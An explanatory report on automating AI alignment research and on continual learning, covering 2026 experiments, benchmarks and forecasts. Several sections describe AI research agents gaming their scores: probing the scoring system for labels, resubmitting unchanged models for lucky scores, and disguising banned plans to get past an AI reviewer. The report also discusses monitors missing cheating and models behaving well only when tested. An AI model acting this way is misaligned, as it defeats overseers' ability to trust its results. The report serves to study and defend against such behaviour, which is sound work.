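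People may also keep a role after AI reaches expert level. Carlsmith distinguishes having an AI that does alignment research as well as the top experts from handing the work over completely. People could review the AI's results while it keeps working, and step in only when they find a problem. But this takes time, and a company in a race may not be willing to wait. If a system keeps changing after deployment, one assessment before the handover may not be enough.

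This reply justifies only some safety research. It gives people a reason to study when they can trust an AI researcher, but not to do every interpretability experiment by hand in the meantime, and it doesn't show that the work needs many people. Carlsmith points out that companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI work in biology and other sciences, and that their methods might transfer to alignment. An academic group could therefore find that a company has already solved its problem. But companies may automate research into more capable models first and turn to other sciences late, which would leave little time to apply what they learn to alignment.

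### Building safety pipelines in advance

Hobbhahn argues that safety teams should start on automation now. He wants them to build pipelines that improve safety as soon as they plug in each new model, just as some coding tools improve on the day a better model comes out.

Before the model is available, the team would prepare checks for whether it hides its abilities, tests for severe misalignment, and automated procedures for attacking models to find their weaknesses. Once the model is available, the team would run the checks and tests in that order. If the model passed, they would use it in the prepared procedures to help make the next model safer. The order matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so the team needs to be able to detect this before relying on the results.

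People would also write well-defined research projects for later systems, and prepare hard-to-game measures for comparing thousands of AI-written proposals when nobody has time to read them all closely. Hobbhahn would like to find safety methods that improve predictably with more computing power, and suggests having a small organisation test each candidate. An example budget of $2.5 million would include $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for computing power for experiments, and $400,000 for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. The funder would pay for larger runs if the results kept improving as the cost rose, and would otherwise close the organisation or try again.

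Hobbhahn expects that AI systems as good as the best safety researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He wants a head start of a few months or years so that people can immediately use each system to make the next one safer. Preparation will remain necessary because each generation of models needs it anew, although any particular pipeline may not last. The ability to find out what the next model can safely do is therefore more valuable to a researcher than expertise in one set of tools.

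A pipeline has to be ready in time to be useful. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post thought setting up the infrastructure to use current models could take more than two years. If so, a small team would do better to build one part that works with the next model than a complete system that later models might replace. Another commenter worried that successfully automating experimental alignment research without better theory could help start runaway AI progress before anyone had a framework that would hold for superintelligence. This commenter thought automated interpretability was especially likely to cause this, though it might also have important benefits.

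### Safety problems with clear scores

Critics of the argument from trust can accept all this and still reply that most safety researchers spend their days writing code, running evaluations and reading records of what models did, not deciding whether to trust AI. Leike reported in January that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading, and that choosing what to study took very little of the team's time. He also said that researchers had found ways to measure progress in several areas, including scalable oversight and the alignment of the models Anthropic sells. Where such measures exist, there is little reason to expect safety research to be automated later than other machine-learning research.

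When safety researchers turn a vague worry into a good measurement, they make the problem easier to hand over to AI. The measurement is valuable, but they shouldn't expect to spend the next five years raising the score on it. This fits Africa's advice to fund people who set directions rather than people who carry out experiments.

Researchers still have to judge whether a score measures the right thing. Leike calls his team's automated audits "very imperfect", and says the team made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks despite devoting much of its scalable-oversight research to them in 2025. He suggests workarounds, such as letting models try many ideas, keeping the interesting results and asking the models to replicate them many times. Replication would catch results that came from luck or a careless run, but it would be less likely to catch mistakes that every copy of the model makes because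 the copies share the same assumptions.

Researchers can test whether people are still needed to find such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Researchers could add a comparison in which AI systems search alone. If people with AI find errors that AI alone misses, human judgement is still adding something, and the missed errors show where to concentrate it. If they don't, the case for keeping people in that part of the checking is much weaker, at least for the kinds of errors the first team knew how to hide.

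## How far safety research has been automated

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents invented and tested their own methods for working on alignment problems. In both, the agents scored well above the human researchers. The results show that AI can already do some safety research, but how much it can do depends on what people prepare beforehand.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

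In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong generalisation. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. A weak model with half a billion parameters labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a way to train a strong model with four billion parameters on those labels without teaching it the mistakes.

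The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each had an isolated workspace, the code for the existing methods, and access to a forum where the agents shared results. People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction and let it decide how to proceed. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of steps had worked less well because agents had to run a full experiment even when a quick test would have shown that the idea rested on a false assumption. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches and improved more slowly.

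The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per hour of agent work, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

One of their methods, which scored 0.75, compares the strong model's internal representations of the training examples. If the examples most similar to a given one mostly have the opposite label, the weak teacher probably mislabeled it. The method ranks the examples by this and three other signals, then trains the strong model on the top-ranked half. Wen and colleagues call the idea alien, but they could still follow it. They report that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

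The comparison between the agents and the two human researchers is loose. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the researchers would have worked about 112 hours together, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed, kept the one that scored highest, used it to train the next generation and repeated this. Luck therefore probably inflated the agents' score of 0.97, though it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between that and the researchers' 0.23.

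The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In a maths task that involved judging which answers were right, they found that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. In a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing the answer to one example and checking whether the score went up.

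The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Testing on a different set of questions didn't always expose the tricks, because some worked there too. The researchers therefore had the agents develop methods only on the chat task, which was harder to game, and used maths and code to test whether the methods transferred.

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods transferred to maths and code. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much worse on code. They then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they measured the model's initial preferences too crudely, because they tried only one way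 of asking for them. So far, the experiment is better evidence about the agents' research ability than about how to supervise a stronger system.

### Ten alignment failures

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) had already built an agent that reduced safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026) had agents work on ten failures measurable with public benchmarks. The table gives the best result for each failure.

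| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap to a perfect score that the best method closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
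| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

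Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If a model scored 0.4 out of 1 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method had closed half the gap on that benchmark. The overall result was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the failure on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. For example, a method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would get (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or 43%. If it closed none of the gap on the third, its overall result would be zero.

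Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small target model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluation disqualified any method that made the target model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

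For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The improvements mostly held up in Petri, a tool that runs open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents tried to improve the score on only one benchmark, the result didn't carry over. Choosing several different benchmarks for each failure was therefore an important part of the research, and people did that part. The methods also left a lot to fix, including about three-quarters of the gap for sycophancy.

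Chen and colleagues then tested whether a current model could help align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's result was better than the earlier attempt on a full-size model with Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was trying directly to raise the audit score, and the audit covered only ten behaviours, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 may differ much more in overall alignment than their audit scores do.

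### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and could use AI to find papers and write the idea up, but the concept had to be their own. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

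Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts for each failure, and picking the highest of that many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is.

The scoring rule made this difference more important. A human idea got zero if it improved two benchmarks but missed the third, or if it failed the check on general abilities. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. An agent in the same position could see which benchmark was the problem and try again half an hour later. A researcher with a few days and a processor might have done the same. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas, with more time and stronger incentives.

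A team of five agents working for 6.4 hours uses 32 agent-hours, which at the reported $4 an hour costs about $128 in model fees, excluding the processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Even if a researcher who could revise her idea would have beaten the agents, this difference in cost gives a company good reason to run the agents first and ask her to improve on what they find.

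The agents also did about as well without human guidance. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from a single human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Assigned directions did improve the results in the weak-to-strong experiment, but those directions were vague and mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing.

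However, every run in the August study began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach published in 2023. When the team removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run. The agents didn't need a researcher to suggest ideas, but they still relied on published ones. A newly discovered failure with no published research would be a harder test.

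### What people still had to supply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful role in the weak-to-strong experiment was proposing research directions. His account leaves out most of the preparation people did, as the next table shows.

| Part of the research | Weak-to-strong experiment | Ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People chose it | People chose all ten |
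| Score | People chose a measure that needs correct answers | People combined public benchmarks into one number |
| Test data | People built three datasets and removed shortcuts they knew of | People chose the benchmarks, including the hidden ones |
| Direction | People gave each agent a vague one | Agents chose their own equally well |
| Methods and experiments | Agents | Agents |
| Check for cheating | People blocked tricks as they appeared | AI monitors enforced rules that people wrote |

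AI systems have already taken over much of the work of detecting cheating. In the August study, an AI monitor read the records of 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from the attempts with confirmed cheating.

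The true rate may be higher, because a monitor can only report cheating it recognises. The monitor and the agents were both Claude, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent optimising harder for its score could tamper with the scoring. People will need to keep testing the monitors, for example by planting known examples of cheating among the records.

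Later systems might also write the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few records of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it, which the model under test shouldn't be able to recognise as a test. They also suggest training a model on the failures of earlier AI generations to predict those of the next. With both, agents could supply much of the test data and some of the problems. These are still proposals, and a system that learns from past failures may miss an entirely new one.

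Judging whether a score measures the right thing is harder to automate. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) divides research taste into two abilities. Generative taste is how often a system proposes something new before it has seen any score. Evaluative taste is how closely the score a system optimises matches the quality it is supposed to measure. Anthropic's agents had enough generative taste to find methods that worked, but the evaluative taste came mostly from the people who chose the benchmarks.

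Wen and colleagues doubt that agents need much taste in choosing methods, because they can try many and keep what works. They conclude that designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Skill at guessing which training methods will work should therefore lose value sooner than the ability to tell when a benchmark is misleading.

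Carlsmith argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of the work of testing and improving methods for evaluating AI research. One team of agents might search for ways to get a high score on a deception benchmark while the model still deceives people, much as Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts without being asked. Each shortcut would reveal a fault in the benchmark. But someone would still have to decide whether each result was a shortcut or a real improvement, and people disagree about this most where a concept such as deception is poorly defined.

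Africa thinks this conceptual work would benefit most from new ways to check it, such as tools that quickly turn a proposed definition into testable predictions. If two definitions of deception led to different predictions about behaviour in the same situation, agents could run the experiment and help people choose between them. Such tools would let AI take over some work that now depends on human judgement. Africa warns that this could happen with little notice, so researchers who specialise in definitions should watch for it.

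### Disputes over what the results mean

Bowkis and colleagues published their warning about automated alignment three months before the August study. Besides undetected errors and shared assumptions, they argued that AI systems might produce safety arguments that people can't evaluate. They also expected different agents' results to be more alike than different people's, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Agreement among fifty agents may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people.

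Chen and colleagues replied that their problems were comparatively safe to automate. The danger Bowkis and colleagues describe arises when flawed human judgement lets errors through, but the August study used an objective benchmark to test whether a method worked. This is a good answer for the claim that was measured, because a higher deception score on questions the agent never saw doesn't depend on whether the agent persuaded anyone that the method would work.

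The reply is weaker for the larger claim that the model has become safe. People still had to judge that the benchmarks represent how the model will behave in use, and Chen and colleagues accept that the benchmarks are only proxies. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, or measure most of the abilities that a method might have damaged. They also say that their findings may not apply to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research, so they agree with Bowkis and colleagues more than their optimistic title suggests.

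The LessWrong discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues gives an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers had many technical measures of how reliable automated flight systems were, yet some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. The engineers had been checking whether the automation met its specification, and it took specialists in human behaviour to point out that pilots could misunderstand what it was doing. Holding back test data wouldn't have revealed this, because the extra data would also have tested whether the automation met its specification. The hidden benchmarks in the August study have a similar limit. They were chosen to test the same cause of each failure in a new setting, so they could show that a fix was too narrow but not that people had overlooked a different failure.

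Wen and colleagues also worry about arguments people can't follow. They found their agents' methods understandable, but expect methods that are harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results. They suggest training agents to explain their work clearly. The short papers in the August study are a step in that direction. A monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, so a person can at least find out what an agent tried without rerunning it.

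The August study and the weak-to-strong experiment both came from Anthropic, used its models as the researchers, and had Wen and Kirchner among their authors, so the August study isn't an independent replication. Both teams released their code, so outsiders can repeat the work. A useful replication would give the agents a new failure and let people revise their ideas for as long as the agents do. In an outside test by Kirgis and colleagues, experts rejected both machine-produced projects, so success on scored problems may not extend to open-ended ones.

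### Safety's share of computing power

If AI takes over the safety work whose results can be scored well, how much of it a company does will depend more on how many processors it assigns than on how many researchers it employs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figure that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. The share was about 12% for the AI-driven part of that research and development.

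The published shares imply that AI drove about twice as large a fraction of the company's safety computing that week as of its other computing. Suppose the company used 1,000 units of computing power, 300 of them for AI-driven work. Safety would have used 60 units, 36 of them (60%) for AI-driven work, and everything else would have used 940 units, 264 of them (28%) for AI-driven work. The 300 is invented, but the ratio between the two percentages doesn't depend on it. Safety teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, or large training runs that people still direct may take up most of the other computing power.

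The figures don't measure how much safety research Anthropic does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. The two experiments illustrate this, since one cost about $18,000 and the other tested each idea in half an hour on a single processor. One week may also be unrepresentative, particularly if a large training run was under way. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow AI development.

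The share could matter more as the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. An agent could then test far fewer ideas, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The commenter on Wehner's forecast, however, expected long tasks to slow capabilities research more than safety research. Chan and colleagues point out that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

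Chen and colleagues propose looking for short, cheap measurements that predict the results of long, expensive ones. For example, if an agent's behaviour in its first hour reliably predicted whether it would break its owner's rules on the third day, researchers could screen dozens of training methods in the time one full test now takes. Agents could help search for such measurements, but someone would first have to run enough long tests to learn which measurements predict the results correctly.

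## The argument for continual learning, and how soon it may be solved

Safety researchers sometimes need tests that run for days, but nearly every important test in continual learning is long, because the aim is an agent that is better after months of work than it was at the start. This is one reason people expect the field to need human researchers for years. They also point out that today's models mostly can't improve this way, and that standard benchmarks test a model that doesn't change, so automated researchers have no score to raise.

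A new employee who processes invoices might ask for help ten times a day in her first week and once a week by her third month. A language model doing the same job for three months still has the weights it started with. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, the software has only saved notes in a separate database for the model to consult.

### Why new training can erase old abilities

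Developers could keep training a model on what happens at work, but new training can damage what the model already does well. To see why, suppose a model with only two weights predicts how many days a company takes to pay an invoice. For domestic invoices, it predicts the first weight, the base. For foreign ones, it adds the second weight, the adjustment, to the base. It trains first on foreign invoices, which take 2 days, and then on domestic ones, which take 3.

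| Training | Base | Adjustment | Prediction for foreign (correct: 2) | Prediction for domestic (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign invoices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then domestic invoices only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Then domestic only, with a penalty for moving either weight | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Then both kinds together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

While the model trains only on domestic invoices, the adjustment doesn't affect its errors, so training raises the base from 1 to 3 and doesn't change the adjustment. This raises the prediction for foreign invoices from 2 days to 4, although nothing about foreign invoices has changed. The last row shows that the model could have represented both facts. It lost the old one because the new examples included no foreign invoices, so training didn't correct that prediction.

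Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In a large model, billions of weights each contribute to many abilities, so a change that helps with invoices might make the model worse at French. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark, traces the problem to experiments in 1989.

Replay, which mixes old examples with new ones, works well in the table, but developers must have kept the old data and must pay to train on it again. Penalizing changes to weights that mattered before is cheaper. In the table, this penalty halves the damage to the old prediction, but the model learns only half of the new one. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between stability (keeping what the model learned earlier) and plasticity (learning something new).

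### Four ways to make a lesson last

Suppose an agent handling invoices learns that one supplier sends every bill twice. The most direct way to make the agent remember this is to update its weights during use. The system collects records of its work, such as a clerk's rejection of the second bill, and turns them into training examples. It trains a new version of the model on them, checks that this version has kept its older abilities, and replaces the live model with it.

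Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits forgetting by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. A layer that turns 4,000 numbers into another 4,000 has 16 million weights. LoRA can represent a change to that layer as the product of two thin matrices with 32,000 numbers each, so it trains only 0.4% as many weights. *Transformer* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small corrections but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

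Google researchers have tried changing the model's design. Their Titans system, first published in December 2024, runs a small memory module beside a frozen main model, and the module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model layers that change at different speeds. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model forget a little less. The researchers tested Nested Learning on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real-world settings.

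The agent could instead write a note about the supplier. Before each task, the software searches the saved notes and puts the relevant ones into the model's input. A note can also be a skill, meaning step-by-step instructions for a kind of task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that this saved experience stayed useful when a different model used it. But editing can make notes worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a language model kept condensing its saved notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually the agent did worse with them than with no memory.

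Dwarkesh Patel (2025), host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubts that notes can hold everything an agent needs to learn. He imagines teaching the saxophone to a line of students, each of whom plays once and then leaves written advice for the next. No beginner would play well on the first try, however good the advice became.

With a longer context, an agent can keep the full record of its work in its input and doesn't have to decide what to save. But a standard language model compares each new token (a word or part of a word) with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons per new token roughly doubles when the record doubles. Several companies offer models that accept one to two million tokens. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day would fill a two-million-token context in 20 days.

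The remaining route compresses the record into a weight change. The system prompts the model with questions about its work while the record is in its input, and saves the answers. It then trains a copy of the model, or an add-on, to give the same answers without the record. The next session starts with an empty input and a slightly different model. Developers can compare the new model with the old one before switching. The copy may miss anything the questions didn't cover, and it will learn any mistakes in the saved answers.

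| Route | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights during use | Skills and habits, including some that are hard to put into words | Training, checks for forgetting, and perhaps a separate model for each customer |
| Notes and written skills | Facts and procedures that people can read and correct | Writing and searching the notes, and errors when they go out of date |
| Longer context | The whole record, until the input is full | More computing power for every new token |
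| Compressing context into weights | Whatever the practice questions brought out | A training run for each update, and lost detail |

Separate models can be expensive to run. Patel explains in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) that one set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves thousands of requests at once. He estimates that a model fully personalised for one person might need over 100 times as much computing power per request. A large company could spread the cost over its staff, and small add-ons like LoRA would avoid much of it.

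### What people forecast

The forecasters below disagree about dates, but they also disagree about what would count as a solution.

| Date | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | An even chance by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
| June 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | An even chance by the end of 2028 |
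| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | About a decade to fix this and several other gaps |
| December 2025 | Sholto Douglas of Anthropic | A satisfying solution in 2026 |
| February 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi | Skills and context will be good enough, and this will be clear within the year |
| February 2026 | Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy | The problem is more tractable with in-context learning than he had thought |

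Patel's standard is the most demanding. After six months of work, an AI video editor should understand his preferences and his audience as well as a person would. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast with language models. The models improved when he corrected them during a session, but lost the improvement by the next one. He saw no obvious way to add lasting learning to such models, though he noted that the first GPT had come out only about seven years earlier.

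In a reply on Patel's site, Kokotajlo agreed with much of this but expected AI to speed up the research. He argued that once AI is better than any human programmer, algorithms will improve much faster, and an advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 will arrive in 2028.

At the end of 2026, Patel's date is about five and a half years away and Kokotajlo's is two. If Patel's date assumes no help from AI, research would have to go 2.75 times as fast on average to meet Kokotajlo's date. With the 1.7-fold speedup estimated earlier for Anthropic, continual learning would be solved in early 2030. The speedup estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, so it may be too high for a problem that needs new ideas. It could also be too low if AI research keeps accelerating, as Kokotajlo expects.

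His argument also assumes that AI can do most of the research before it can learn on the job. Patel doubts that AI can do whole jobs without continual learning. If that is true of a researcher's job, automated research might stall before it solves continual learning.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects full automation of AI research to come before AI can match the best people at learning from a few examples, because AI can make up for slow learning with more practice, data and computing power. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. AI can do this too, but it is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples. He thinks these are differences of degree and that some ordinary extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems.

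Karpathy's decade was his estimate for fixing several problems with AI agents, of which continual learning was one. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he complained, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," and also listed weak intelligence and trouble using computers. The subtitle of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* calls the problems "tractable, but they're still difficult". Transformer reports that he thought continual learning might be only three to five big papers away.

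By December 2025 Patel had another argument against an early solution. AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he argued would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job (Dwarkesh, 2025). But a company that expected a solution in two years could still earn a lot from those skills in the meantime, so its spending is weak evidence of its forecast.

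Mowshowitz questioned whether changing the weights was worth the trouble, because companies release better models every few months. Customers would have to either teach each new model what the old one had learned in its weights or stay on the old model, whereas they can move notes to the new one. He had already replied to Patel at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, written under the name Zvi, and was less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

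Ball changed his mind after using coding agents. When he started a new project, an agent looked through his earlier ones, found a data problem from two months before and planned around it, much as an experienced colleague would. But coding is a favourable case for learning from text, because programmers leave written records of most of their work. Written records are less likely to capture skills such as an editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long.

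### What the 2026 benchmarks measured

A system that answers questions about a long history it has been given may only be looking things up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system demonstrates learning only if feedback improves its later behaviour relative to a suitable control. An improving score isn't enough, because the later tasks might be easier.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system in two ways on the same tasks. In one it kept its experience from task to task, and in the other it started each task afresh. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

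(score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has gained 0.15 of the available 0.60, or 25%.

In one of the benchmark's six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that discovers this early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes false. Agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

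The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in its input, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain, compared with 18.2% for the same model with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems, although with GPT-5.4 a memory system called Mem0 did about as well. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, achieved only 19.5% with its full history. The margins of error overlap, but this is still a reason not to assume that a more capable model will learn more from experience.

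*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the final test the same and changed what came before it. In one part, an agent asks up to 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation behind a strange story. Of the five models tested, only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly improved after seeing the solutions to six other stories, raising its average score from 24 to 37 out of 100.

Another part used mathematical computations. Qwen solved 94% of new cases when given a worked example with an explanation and code, but 6% when given only the example's question and answer. An agent at work often sees that an invoice was rejected without being told why, so the answer-only test may be closer to what Patel has in mind. Of the seven models that took that test, GPT-5.4 did best, at 34%, and three solved none.

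*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a chip design, then uses what it found to diagnose a bug, adapt a fix, check the chip's security and write a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in the Claude Code software, passed 47.67% of all levels when allowed to revise each failed answer once.

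Strict scoring lowers that figure, which is also less informative about learning than it may seem. A level counts as passed only if the work meets every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items, and every level after a failure counts as failed too. Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 of 120 tasks, then 68 of 103 second levels, 47 of 68 third levels, 40 of 47 fourth levels and 28 of 40 fifth levels. The pass rate among the remaining tasks doesn't collapse at later levels. But hard tasks drop out early and the checklists get longer, so these numbers don't show whether experience helped. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that testing this would need a separate comparison in which the agent's memory is reset before each task.

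The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models, an agent program called Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of levels on average, while another, OpenClaw, passed 16.8%. Hermes-Agent may manage memory better, or it may just use tools better.

These results partly support Mowshowitz and Ball. Models with fixed weights do learn something from their history, and better software may help a lot. But in the one benchmark that measured this directly, the best system achieved a quarter of the possible gain, and the longest sequences had only tens of tasks. Models released since then may do better.

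Douglas's forecast looks doubtful, although none of the three benchmarks tested systems that change their weights, and a company may have a better unpublished method. But in August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as something yet to come. It's too early to judge Patel's forecast of 2032 or Karpathy's forecast of a decade.

### Methods that change the weights, and what AI contributed

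People are still finding better ways to put new facts into a model's weights. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could already have seen the answers. A language model then wrote news stories, questions, and right and wrong answers about these events, and the researchers trained other models on this material.

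With Google's Gemma 3, Synapse reached 79% accuracy, compared with 54% for one of the best earlier methods. Its advantage was greatest on questions that linked several events. Database lookup still worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. An agent may therefore do best with both, using its weights for how events are connected and a database for exact figures. The researchers haven't tested whether Synapse can keep up with real news.

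Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investor Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. If he's right, forgetting may be an easier problem than deciding what an agent should learn from a week of messy experience at work. Liu lists that decision among the unsolved parts, since current methods still depend on people to prepare the data.

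AI has started to change other models' weights. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Astra was fixing a known bug, and the models it worked on were thousands of times smaller than itself. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who wasn't involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier human-led experiments.

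Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities reported that a 27-billion-parameter model had edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its weights, graded answers to practice problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

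This isn't yet continual learning. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. Nobody had independently repeated the result by late November. People also designed the procedure, and the model found particular edits. Solving continual learning would mean finding a general method that keeps working as the edits add up. Still, a computer can score each edit automatically, so agents could search for better procedures much as they search for better training settings.

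### How well the argument holds

Models' lack of an ability shows that the problem matters, but not that people will be the ones to solve it. At the start of 2026, models also couldn't solve most of the hardest problems in FrontierMath.

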